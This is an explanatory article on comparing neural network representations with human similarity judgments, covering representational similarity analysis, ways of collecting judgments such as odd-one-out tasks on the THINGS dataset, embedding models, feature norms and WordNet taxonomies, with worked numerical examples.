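# Human similarity judgments as the reference for neural network representations

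## What it means to compare a network with human similarity judgments

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Researchers often want to know how a trained network organises its inputs, for example whether pictures of dogs and wolves produce nearly the same internal state while pictures of dogs and teapots produce very different ones. A common way to evaluate that organisation is to compare it with human similarity judgments. Researchers ask people how alike the items in a set are, measure how similar the network's internal states are for the same items, and compute how well the two sets of similarities agree.

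A similarity structure is the pattern of which items in a set are close to which others. It can come from a person, a network or a measuring instrument. Researchers score the network against the similarity structure that comes from people, which is called the human reference. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning all do this kind of work, often under different names. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) surveys all three fields and uses "representational alignment" for how closely the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

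### From activations to a dissimilarity matrix

When a network processes a picture, each unit produces a number called its activation. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which is also a point in space, so a layer of 1,000 units gives a point with 1,000 coordinates. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a brain region in the same way, with one axis for each neuron and one point for each pattern of activity. The distance between the points for two items measures how differently the system responds to them.

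A toy case shows all the steps. Take four animals, dolphin (D), shark (S), cow (C) and horse (H), and a layer with only two units. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the dolphin picture produces activations of 2 and 1, the shark 0 and 1, the cow 10 and 1, and the horse 7 and 8. The straight-line distance between cow and horse is then √(3² + 7²), or about 7.6, while dolphin and shark lie only 2 apart. Doing this for every pair fills a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one number for each pair of items:

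| | D | S | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| S | 2.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| C | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| H | 8.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 0 |

The diagonal holds zeros because nothing differs from itself, and the lower half repeats the upper, so four animals give six numbers that matter.

Straight-line distance is one of several possible measures. Kriegeskorte and Kievit name correlation distance as a popular one. It is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors, and it ignores the overall level of activity. If one picture raises every unit's activation by the same amount relative to another picture, the correlation distance between them is zero, but the straight-line distance is not. A network therefore has a separate dissimilarity matrix for each layer and each distance measure, and a researcher has to choose which to use.

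### Correlating two matrices

Now suppose people have ranked the same six pairs from most to least alike, which is one of several ways to collect similarity judgments. They put cow and horse first and dolphin and shark second, but the network's distances reverse those two pairs. The two rankings also differ on whether the cow or the horse is less like a shark.

| Pair | People's rank | Network's distance | Network's rank | Squared difference in rank |
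|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH | 1 | 7.6 | 2 | 1 |
| DS | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| DC | 3 | 8.0 | 3 | 0 |
| DH | 4 | 8.6 | 4 | 0 |
| SC | 5 | 10.0 | 6 | 1 |
| SH | 6 | 9.9 | 5 | 1 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their dissimilarity matrices for the same items. The usual coefficient is Spearman's, which uses only ranks. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair of items and n is the number of pairs. Here the squared differences add up to 4 and n is 6, so the result is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

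Ranks are useful here because human ratings and network distances share no unit. Nobody knows how many steps on a rating scale correspond to a distance of 7.6 in activation space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend a rank correlation when a researcher cannot assume a linear relation between the two sets of dissimilarities. However, ranks discard information about how much the distances differ. In the toy network, dolphin and shark are very close together, and every other pair is at least 7.6 apart. If the shark were 7.5 from the dolphin and the order of the pairs stayed the same, the score would still be 0.89, even though the network would barely group the two sea animals.

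A score of 0.89 is weak evidence when it comes from only four animals. The standard check, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, is to shuffle the item labels on one of the matrices and see how often the shuffled version scores as well as the real one. Four animals allow only 24 arrangements of the labels, and two of them reach 0.89, the true one and the one that swaps cow and horse. The probability of scoring this well by chance is therefore 2 in 24, or about 8 percent, which misses the customary 5 percent threshold. The score would also have been the same if the network had swapped cow and horse. Real studies use more items. The matrices in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), which come from two kinds of brain recording and from the layers of a network, cover 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs.

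### Where the method came from

The idea behind this comparison predates the networks. In *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations* (1970), the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that an inner state need not resemble the thing it stands for, contrary to a very old picture of the mind. On their account, whatever goes on in someone who sees a square need not itself be square, but it should be more closely related to what goes on when the same person sees a rectangle than to what goes on when they see a flash of green light. The resemblance to look for is second-order, meaning that it holds between the relations among internal states and the relations among some other set of things, rather than between single states and single things.

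Their experiment used the shapes of 15 US states, which make 105 pairs. People judged how similar the two states in each pair were in shape. In one condition they were given only the names, so they had to recall the shapes, and in another they were shown drawn outlines. The two sets of judgments agreed closely. Tversky (1979), in *Pictorial representations in adults and children*, cites the result as evidence that people keep general information about shape in memory.

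Shepard and Chipman compared two matrices of human similarity judgments, one made from memory and one made by looking at the outlines of the states. They used the real outlines more loosely, to interpret a map of the judgments. They made the map by multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane so that the distances between them fit the judged similarities as well as possible, and found that states of similar elongation and outline lay near each other. They did not compute a physical measure of shape, such as the overlap between two outlines, and correlate the judgments with it. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the survey named above, cite the experiment as an example of correlating similarity judgments with the features that objects share, which makes the experiment sound more like a test of the judgments against physical features than it was.

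Such a test needs items whose physical relations the experimenter knows in advance. In *Perceptual-cognitive explorations of a toroidal set of free-form stimuli* (1973), Shepard and Gregory Cermak generated closed curves from a formula, so that each curve had a known position in a parameter space. They found that judged similarity closely matched distance in that space. Florin Cutzu and Shimon Edelman did something similar with computer-drawn, animal-like solids in *Faithful representation of similarities among three-dimensional shapes in human vision* (1996). They recovered the layout of the solids from people's responses, and in one experiment it scored 0.99 out of 1 on an index of agreement with the true layout. Randomly reordered points scored 0.86 on the same index, so scores need to be compared with chance. The recovery got worse when they moved the parts of each animal to a common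 centre, producing a meaningless star shape. People's similarity structure followed the physical one better for shapes that resembled familiar things.

### From judgments to brains and networks

Neuroscientists took up second-order comparison because it doesn't require matching a network's units to recording sites in the brain. To compare recordings from a patch of visual cortex directly with a network that might model it, a laboratory would need to know which unit corresponds to which site, and usually nobody knows. The same difficulty arises between two people's brains, or between a monkey's and a human's. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing dissimilarity matrices instead of activity patterns. A matrix has a row and a column for each item and none for neurons or units, so any two matrices for the same items can be compared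 entry by entry. The researchers tried this on brain scans of people looking at objects and on computational models of widely varying complexity, and they gave the method its name.

Behavioural data can also be made into a matrix, whether they are similarity judgments, reaction times or the rates at which people confuse one item with another. Two matrices often agree only in part, even when both come from humans. Kriegeskorte and Kievit compare one from the human inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, with one from people's judgments of the same images. Both separate animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but the judgments separate human from nonhuman and man-made from natural much more strongly than the brain activity does. A set of pictures can therefore have several human similarity structures, depending on what researchers measure, and a network that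 matches the judgments has matched only one of them.

### Two claims that one number can serve

Researchers who report a high score usually want to claim more than that two columns of ranks agree. They may want to say what the network *represents*, which involves the notion of content. The content of an internal state is what the state is about, and the state can be right or wrong about it. If a network state has *dolphin* as its content and a picture of a porpoise activates it, the network has made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state content. A similarity structure alone is not obviously enough. Waves sort the pebbles on some beaches by size, so that neighbouring stones are alike, but no pebble's position is an error about anything.

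Neuroscientists use the word "representation" more freely. For Kriegeskorte and Kievit, content can be a visual image, a sound, a goal or a planned action, and the points in their spaces stand for pieces of it. They call their table of distances between activity patterns a "representational dissimilarity matrix". The name is harmless as a label, but it applies to any such table, even one from a system whose states don't represent anything, so using it doesn't show that the states are representations.

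A researcher who says that a network has organised the animals well, without making a claim about content, might mean one of two things. The human claim is that the network's similarity structure resembles that of human judgment. The world claim is that it mirrors relations that hold in the world whatever people judge. Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, defends a version of the world claim for vision, arguing that the similarities inside a perceptual system correspond to similarities among the shapes outside it. The idea also appears in Mallory's *Representation in LLMs*, which distinguishes several kinds of representation in language models, including a structural kind in which relations among the internal states correspond to relations among the things they represent.

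The 0.89 is evidence for the human claim, though only for four animals. It is much less clear whether it supports the world claim, because the comparison used no measurements of the animals themselves. The network may have learned from human captions to group dolphins with sharks, or people and the network may both be responding to a real likeness, since dolphins and sharks share a streamlined body and a habitat. The number would be the same in either case. There is also more than one kind of similarity in the world. Dolphins are shaped more like sharks but are more closely related to cows, so the same network matrix could match similarity in body shape but not in ancestry.

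To test whether a network's similarities match those in the world, a researcher needs a third similarity matrix, from a measurement that doesn't depend on human judgment. The network's correlation with people only limits what its correlation with that measurement can be. If *a* is the correlation between network and people, and *b* is the correlation between people and the measurement, then the correlation between network and measurement must lie within √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of *ab*. With *a* at 0.89 and *b* at 0.5, it can be anything from 0.05 to 0.84, so the network might match the measurement better than people do, or hardly at all. If *b* is 0.9, the lower limit rises to about 0.6, and agreement with people starts to be evidence of agreement with the measurement.

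The inference from people to the world is sometimes sound, but it depends on *b*, which no comparison between the network and people can provide. Muttenthaler and colleagues concede something close to this when they write that similarity methods leave open how to assess whether two representations capture the same information about the world. A researcher who treats human judgment as the correct answer has assumed a value for *b* without measuring it. If the researcher then reports that the network has learned how animals are related, part of that conclusion was already assumed in the choice of reference. For any such comparison, we should therefore ask what a match with human similarity judgments allows us to conclude, and where the researcher has assumed what the comparison was meant to show.

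## Collecting similarity judgments and turning them into a matrix

The toy example took the human ranking of the six animal pairs as given. A real ranking comes from people doing a task, and a different task might produce a different ranking. Most researchers ask participants to rate pairs on a scale, arrange items on a screen, or pick the odd one out of three.

### Rating pairs on a scale

A participant sees two items, rates how alike they are, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 7, and repeats this for every pair. In *Inverse MDS*, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) showed one shape at the left end of an on-screen bar, and the participant dragged a second shape along the bar, placing it further away the less alike the two seemed. Each rating, or the average of several people's ratings, goes directly into the matrix cell for that pair.

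Rating every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 45 for 10 items, 1,225 for 50 and 4,950 for 100. Kriegeskorte and Mur consider the task feasible only for small sets. Participants also can't see their earlier answers, so what they mean by a 5 may change over a long session. Different people may also give different ratings to pairs they consider equally similar.

One advantage of rating over the quicker methods is that it can record judgments that no arrangement of points in space could match. Because people judge each pair separately, they can rate A as close to B and B as close to C, but A as extremely far from C.

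Some researchers ask participants to compare pairs instead of rating each pair on a scale. In Li, Groos and Bent (2026, *Aligned Machine*), participants saw two pairs at a time and chose the pair that was more alike. This avoids the problem that participants may interpret a rating of 5 differently. However, there are far more pairs of pairs than pairs, so researchers can test only a small fraction of the possible comparisons for a large set of items.

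### Arranging items on a screen

In a spatial arrangement task, the participant drags small pictures around a screen, putting similar things close together and dissimilar things far apart. The distances between the pictures become the dissimilarities. Placing one picture fixes its distance to every picture already there, so 100 pictures need only 100 placements to give a first complete matrix.

A flat screen can't show every similarity structure. If four items are all equally dissimilar, the participant has to distort something, because four points on a plane can't all be the same distance apart (in a square, the diagonals are longer than the sides). Any three of the items would fit without distortion, as an equilateral triangle. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore propose the multi-arrangement method, in which the participant first arranges all the items and then a series of smaller subsets.

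A program chooses each subset to include the pairs with the weakest evidence so far. These tend to be pairs placed close together in the first arrangement, because the same slip of the hand distorts a small distance proportionally more than a large one. If the full set includes several faces among tools and animals, the participant will probably crowd the faces into one corner. The program can then show the faces alone, and the participant spreads them over the whole screen. Because this enlarges the distances between the faces, the program rescales each arrangement before averaging the distances for each pair. Kriegeskorte and Mur also describe a more laborious alternative, which starts from a guess at the full matrix, predicts the arrangement each subset should have produced, and adjusts the guess to improve the predictions.

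Kriegeskorte and Mur tested the arrangement method on four volunteers and 12 shapes. Matrices from two sessions a few days apart correlated at 0.93, about the same as for pair ratings. The arrangement matrices correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with those from two pair-by-pair methods, which correlated with each other at 0.96. Arranging therefore gave nearly the same result as rating, though there may be a small difference, and the test used simple shapes, which give people few grounds to differ. The method's main attraction is that it can handle many images. Kriegeskorte and Mur mention a set of 96 object images, which has 4,560 pairs, and *MM-MDS* (Hout, Goldinger and Brady, 2014) used screen arrangements to collect similarities within 240 categories of 16 or 17 photographs each.

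### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures and clicks on the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar of three pairs. The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports that workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk judged triplets in batches of 20, for ten cents a batch, and took a median of 2.8 seconds per triplet. The researchers told them to focus on the objects and let them decide what makes one odd.

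People can pick the odd one out of three items without using a scale or putting anything into words. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, suggest a further advantage over tasks that ask which of several items is most like a reference item. A reference item might lead people to compare everything on its most striking feature alone. When none of the three items is the reference, people have to consider three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to work for all of them. The researchers call this speculation, and it probably is.

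The price is the number of triplets, which grows with the cube of the number of items.

| Items | Placements in one arrangement | Pairs to rate | Possible triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,854 | 1,854 | 1,717,731 | 1,060,412,604 |

One person would need more than 90 years of nonstop work to judge every THINGS triplet once, at 2.8 seconds each. Martin Hebart and three co-workers published a first set of 1.46 million judgments in 2020. The 2023 collection has 4.70 million from 12,340 people, after the researchers excluded about 15 percent of the responses, mostly from workers who clicked too fast or too repetitively. That is still less than half a percent of the possible triplets.

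### From choices to a matrix

For a small set of items, the similarity of two items can be calculated directly as the proportion of trials containing both in which people picked the third item as the odd one out. Dissimilarity is one minus this value. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, did this for 48 of the THINGS objects. They collected two or three answers for each of the 17,296 possible triplets, so people judged every pair alongside each of the other 46 objects.

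Even with 4.70 million judgments for the full set, each pair of objects appeared only about eight times, with eight arbitrary third objects out of a possible 1,852. Counting how often people matched a pair therefore gives only a very rough estimate of its similarity, so researchers fit a model that uses people's choices on other, related triplets.

The usual model gives every pair of items a similarity S and turns similarities into choice probabilities with a formula called the softmax. For a triplet a, b, c, the probability that people pick a and b as the most similar pair is

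P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)).

Zheng and colleagues use a tomato, milk and a table as an example. Suppose the similarity is 1.5 for tomato and milk and 0 for each of the other two pairs, which are invented values. The exponentials are then 4.48, 1 and 1, so the model puts tomato and milk together with probability 4.48/6.48, or 0.69. The other two pairs get 0.15 each.

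If wine replaces the table, with a similarity of 1.25 to the tomato and 2.0 to the milk, the exponentials become 4.48 for tomato and milk, 3.49 for tomato and wine, and 7.39 for milk and wine. The probability of pairing tomato with milk drops to 4.48/15.36, or 0.29, and the most likely pair is now milk and wine. The similarity of tomato and milk is still 1.5, so the drop comes entirely from changing the third item.

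Once the similarities are known, a researcher can fill in the whole matrix by computing the probability for a pair with each possible third item and averaging. Zheng and colleagues tested this on their 48 objects, using a model trained on no triplets that contained two of the 48. The model predicted only 59 percent of individual choices, but its matrix correlated at 0.90 with the matrix from counting. The matrices can agree this closely because individual choices are noisy and each matrix cell averages over many of them.

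### Where the similarities come from

Over a million and a half separate similarities would be far too many to estimate from these data. Zheng and colleagues instead give each object a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and define the similarity of two objects as the dot product of their embeddings, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. Their method, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), looks for embeddings that make people's actual choices probable. It allows no negative numbers, and a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers pushes most of them towards zero.

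Without restrictions of this kind, the positions in the list would have no meaning of their own. Rotating all the points together leaves every dot product unchanged, so infinitely many sets of axes would predict the choices equally well. The restrictions favour axes on which most objects score zero and a few score high, and people find these much easier to interpret.

The penalty also largely determines the number of dimensions. Suppose two dimensions are duplicates, and two objects score 1 on both. Together, the dimensions add 2 to the dot product and 2 to each object's penalty. A single dimension with a score of 1.41 adds the same 2 to the dot product but only 1.41 to each object's penalty, so the fitting procedure merges the duplicates. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and ended with 49 that were not close to zero. A typical object used 14 of them.

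VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), a successor to SPoSE, estimates each object's score on each dimension together with its uncertainty. SPoSE's penalty shrinks large scores along with small ones, whereas VICE assumes that each score is either very close to zero or drawn from a wide range. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects very probably score above zero on it. With the full set of 1.46 million judgments, VICE predicted people's choices no better than SPoSE (63.8 against 63.7 percent), but Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues found that it used about 44 dimensions rather than 52, and that more of its dimensions reappeared when they restarted the fitting from different random numbers. With a tenth of the data or less, it predicted choices better than SPoSE. When Hebart and colleagues refitted SPoSE to the larger collection, they got 66 dimensions. The count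 varies so much with the method and the amount of data that none of these figures should be taken as the number of dimensions in the human mind.

The dimensions have no names at first, so researchers name each one by looking at the objects that score highest on it. If those are all animals, they call the dimension "animal-related". To rely less on the researcher's judgment, Zheng and colleagues also predicted each dimension from feature norms, which are tables of the properties that people list for concepts, and looked at which properties carried the most weight. One dimension was associated with "made of metal" and another with "is red". The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58, so the listed properties only partly explain a typical dimension.

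Naming a dimension can also be premature. Some of the 49 dimensions split when the data grew, including one that became separate dimensions for plants and the colour green, so the name "plants" would have been only partly right for the original. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* (2025) checks dimensions without naming them. Its 21 new participants rated videos of actions on 28 SPoSE dimensions, each of which they knew only from example videos. Similarities computed from these ratings correlated at 0.78 with the model's, so people could at least learn and use the dimensions.

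This approach began with odd-one-out choices but also works with other similarity data. In *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extract sparse, non-negative dimensions from any similarity matrix, including one with missing cells. They choose the number of dimensions by hiding some cells and testing how well the remaining cells predict them.

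### How well could any model do?

People disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. *From fluffy to valuable*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, gives the example of a koala, a pretzel and a doormat. One person might reject the pretzel because the other two are fluffy, while another might reject the doormat because it is inorganic. A model that gives one answer per triplet cannot predict both choices. The best score any such model could reach is called the noise ceiling.

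To estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy, the THINGS researchers showed 1,000 triplets to 25 people each. If 15 of the 25 pick the pretzel as the odd one out, the best possible prediction is "pretzel", which is right 60 percent of the time. The ceiling is the average of that share over all the triplets. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports it as 67.22 ± 1.04 percent. Random guessing is right a third of the time, so SPoSE and VICE, at about 64 percent, get about nine-tenths of the way from chance to the ceiling. Researchers also compare image networks against chance and this ceiling.

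The estimate is probably a little too high. If 25 people chose at random, the most popular of the three items would still get around 43 percent of the votes on average, and the calculation would count this as agreement. For triplets with a clear favourite, the error is negligible.

In the 2023 data, Hebart and colleagues found ceilings of 68 to 69 percent when they repeated the measurement, including on two new sets of triplets. Some people saw the same triplet twice, at least 16 trials apart, and repeated their choice 86 percent of the time, though memory may have helped them. The gap between 86 percent and the ceilings still suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people and only some of it from carelessness. A model given each person's identity could, in principle, predict well over 67 percent of choices.

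### What the procedure puts into the matrix

THINGS consists of objects that have a noun in American English and can be shown in a photograph. Hebart and colleagues name this as a possible source of bias. Objects without such a noun are missing, and kinds of objects with many English nouns get many rows in the matrix.

A pair's counted similarity depends on the other items in the set, even when people's judgments stay the same. In the invented numbers above, people pair tomato with milk 69 percent of the time when the third item is the table and 29 percent when it is wine. If nine out of ten third items behave like the table and the rest like wine, counting gives tomato and milk a similarity of 0.65. If half behave like the table and half like wine, it gives 0.49. The fitted similarity S is less affected by the mix of items, provided the softmax model is right.

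The participants also judged photographs without captions, one photograph per object. Zheng and colleagues point out that when three objects have little in common, people may put two of them together because both pictures are very red. That choice then enters the matrix as similarity between the two objects, even though it was based on the particular photographs.

Instructions that leave the criterion for similarity open keep the experimenter's theory out of the data, but each participant still applies a criterion, perhaps a new one for every triplet. The matrix reflects the mixture they used. If the researchers had told people to judge by size or by colour, which Zheng and colleagues suggest as a next step, the same photographs would have produced a different matrix.

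Averaging over people is the least visible of these choices. Suppose half the participants always judge by what a thing is made of, and the other half by what it is for. The pooled matrix then gives middling similarities to pairs that share only a material or only a use, and it doesn't match any participant's judgments. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues say that pooling requires assuming either that everyone in the population shares the same mental representation or that individuals vary randomly around it. They add that a chef may sort food differently from other people. The THINGS data can't do much to test the assumption, because most triplets got only one response, from whoever happened to be online, although the 86 percent figure counts against the stricter version, in which everyone shares the same representation.

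### Does a pair have one similarity at all?

Besides competing with the other two items, the third might change how alike they seem. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is distance in a space, because people's judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. Kriegeskorte and Mur give the standard examples. People may judge Korea to be more similar to China than China is to Korea, but a distance is the same in both directions. A cat and a dog may also seem more alike when a bird is added to the set.

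Defenders of spatial models responded by letting the weight of each dimension depend on the context, and Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances weighted this way can match human judgments very well. In the toy example, the dolphin, shark and cow can be placed on two dimensions, habitat (sea 1, land 0) and ancestry (mammal 1, fish 0). The dolphin is then at (1, 1), the shark at (1, 0) and the cow at (0, 1). With a weight of 0.8 on habitat and 0.2 on ancestry, the dolphin lies √0.2, or 0.45, from the shark and √0.8, or 0.89, from the cow. If the weights are swapped, as they might be in a biology lesson, the dolphin is closer to the cow, even though the coordinates are the same. Context-dependent weights can also explain asymmetry. If the item that comes first influences the weights, the distance between Korea and China can differ depending on which is presented first.

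This explanation is more convincing when the weights are constrained. If a theorist can choose new weights after seeing each judgment, the model can fit nearly any result and explains very little. The model becomes testable when the positions stay fixed across contexts and something other than the judgment itself predicts the weights.

Context effects are a problem for RSA, which needs a single matrix. Suppose people find X closer to A than to B, closer to B than to C, and closer to C than to A. No matrix with one number per pair can represent all three judgments. The odd-one-out task could easily produce such a loop, because each comparison takes place in a different triplet. Kriegeskorte and Mur accept that where such effects occur, their method will yield a compromise between the matrices for different contexts. A matrix averaged over third items is also a compromise of this kind.

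Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, tried to build context into the comparison with networks. They reused human judgments from a dataset that Brett Roads and Bradley Love introduced in 2021, for which participants saw one photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like the one in the middle. The researchers turned each trial into six odd-one-out problems, each made of the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, with the middle picture as context. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog looks like the odd one out without context, since the other two are vehicles, but people left out the canoe when the middle picture was a deer.

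Their model uses the context picture to reweight directions in a network's image space, much as Nosofsky proposed, and then computes similarity from the reweighted image vectors. They compared it with a model that had also learned from the human choices but ignored the context picture. Using the context picture raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points on three networks, each tested with and without earlier training on human similarity judgments. The best result rose from 59.8 to 68.7 percent, and the weakest network's from 46.0 to 53.9 percent.

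The gain is consistent but hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the problems. The "odd" picture is always one that a participant had judged less like the middle picture than the other two. Participants weren't asked whether those two resembled each other, and Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes it. A model without access to the middle picture therefore lacks the information participants used to choose. The reported comparisons don't include a natural control, which is a rule that ignores how the three pictures relate to each other and discards whichever is least like the middle one. If this rule did as well, the result would be little evidence that context changes the similarity between two other things.

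This method also cannot capture asymmetry. In an odd-one-out task no item comes first, so the Korea and China effect cannot appear in the data, and the model's similarity is the same in both directions by construction.

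## Choosing among judgments, feature norms and taxonomies

Similarity judgments show which things people group together, such as a tomato with milk, but not why. Feature norms come closer to recording the reasons, because people list the properties of each thing and researchers calculate similarity from the overlap between lists. A taxonomy needs no participants, because someone has already sorted things into kinds and subkinds. Any of these can serve as the human reference for a network, and the choice can change the network's score.

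### From lists of properties to similarities

One much-used set of feature norms comes from the University of Leuven in Belgium. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) describes how the norms were collected. Each of 1,003 people received six to ten words, drawn from the names of 129 animals and 166 man-made objects, and tried to list ten features for each. They were asked for different kinds of features, including what the thing looks or smells like, what people use it for and where it comes from. Their answers contained about 2,600 different features. Four raters then marked whether each feature was true of each concept, which took hundreds of thousands of decisions.

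The raters make up for features that people forget to list. For example, if someone describing a turtle lists "lays eggs" but someone describing a crocodile doesn't, the raw lists make the two animals look more different than people believe they are.

Each concept now has a row of numbers, one per feature. Suresh and colleagues entered a 1 if at least one of the four raters had accepted the feature and a 0 otherwise, so a feature that convinced one rater counts as much as a feature that convinced all four. They then compared the rows by their cosine. For rows of ones and zeros, this is the number of shared features divided by the square root of the product of the two feature counts. Here are some invented lists:

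| Feature | Toad | Crocodile | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| has legs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lays eggs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| can swim | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| has poisonous skin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has teeth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has a tail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has a handle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| is made of metal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The toad has four features, the crocodile five, and they share three, so their similarity is 3/√(4 × 5), or 0.67. The toad and the hammer share no features, so their similarity is 0.

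People rarely write that a toad has a heart, has eyes, breathes and is alive. Adding those four features to both animals raises their similarity to 7/√(8 × 9), or 0.82. Adding a feature that is true of everything, such as having weight, would raise the similarity of the toad and the hammer to 0.19. Such additions could go on indefinitely, because any two things share as many trivial properties as one cares to think up. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used this point to criticize the notion of similarity in 1972. Feature norms give usable numbers only because people leave out most true features and list the ones they find worth mentioning. The norms are therefore a human reference even when every feature in them is true.

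Suresh and colleagues' work with the language model GPT-3 suggests how much feature lists leave out. They had it list features for 30 concepts, which filled 786 of the 17,400 cells in the table of concepts and features. When they asked it about every cell, it answered yes 7,845 times. Some of those answers are probably wrong (it had listed wings as a feature of an anvil), but errors would have to be extremely common to account for a tenfold rise.

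Lists also miss whatever people can't easily put into words, such as the way a cat walks. And someone has to decide what counts as one feature. When Suresh and colleagues coded GPT-3's answers, they split "has a long neck" into "has neck" and "has long neck". If the crocodile's teeth were likewise listed as both "has teeth" and "has sharp teeth", its similarity to the toad would drop from 0.67 to 0.61.

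### Distances in a taxonomy

Researchers most often use WordNet as the taxonomy for words. It is an electronic dictionary that the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton began in the 1980s, drawing on theories of how people store words in memory. Its nouns form a hierarchy in which each entry links to the more general kinds above it. Miller later described WordNet as a dictionary for computer programs, since ordinary dictionaries serve human readers, but he and his colleagues did not build it to evaluate neural networks.

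The simplest distance in a taxonomy is path length, the number of links on the shortest route between two entries. In the small taxonomy that Nava and Wyart (2026) use in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, organism is at the top, with plant and animal below it. Flower and tree are below plant, and bird and fish are below animal. The route from bird to tree goes up through animal to organism, then down through plant, so the distance is 4. Bird and fish are only 2 apart.

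These distances are crude. The tree's seven entries make 21 pairs but only four different distances, so most pairs are tied, and the short formula used for Spearman's coefficient in the toy example no longer applies. Bird is 2 links from both fish and organism, although a bird is an organism and not a fish. Links also differ in how large a difference in meaning they span. The full WordNet has further categories between bird and animal, such as vertebrate, and restoring them would lengthen the path from bird to tree without making birds and trees any less similar. Some nouns have several parents, and Nava and Wyart had to keep one for each, so they chose the parent that put the noun deepest in the hierarchy.

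It is also unclear what a match with WordNet shows. WordNet's animal categories largely follow zoology, with dolphins among the mammals, so a network that matches them might reflect biological descent or what English speakers have learned to say about it. For tools and furniture, no outside fact like descent determines the categories, so the hierarchy reflects the decisions of the people who compiled it.

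### Reading a taxonomy off a language model

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It turns the text so far into a vector and computes the dot product of that vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with larger dot products are more probable.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked what these vectors would look like if the model had a separate direction for each concept. Moving the text's vector in the "animal" direction should make animal words more probable without affecting unrelated matters. Moving it from "bird" towards "fish" should change the kind of animal without changing how probable an animal is. From requirements like these, they derived that a hierarchy should appear as right angles. For example, if the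 vector for animal is (3, 0), the vector for mammal might be (3, 2). The difference between them, (0, 2), is perpendicular to the animal vector because their dot product is zero. The vectors for kinds that exclude one another, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, should form the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

To test this, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Google's model Gemma, and added Meta's LLaMA-3 in the published version. They report that the predicted right angles and shapes appear. In slides for their conference talk, they compare the cosines between concept vectors with WordNet's path lengths and conclude that the cosines capture how the concepts are related.

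*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same right angles and shapes appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. A small calculation shows one way this could happen. If four tokens have vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to one another, and a concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then a "parent" made of all four tokens has the vector (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and a "child" made of the first two has (½, ½, 0, 0). The child's vector minus the parent's is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to the parent's. This holds whether or not the tokens are related in meaning, because it depends only on the child's tokens being among the parent's. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway in a space with 2,048 dimensions, like that of the Gemma version Nava and Wyart used.

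Park and colleagues use a more elaborate method than averaging to estimate their vectors, so the calculation doesn't refute them. It does show that the control that matters is random words in groups nested like the real concepts. Nava and Wyart's control for the right-angle test instead gave each child a wrong parent, and the angles moved well away from 90 degrees. But a wrong parent usually doesn't contain the child's words, so this control can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of nesting.

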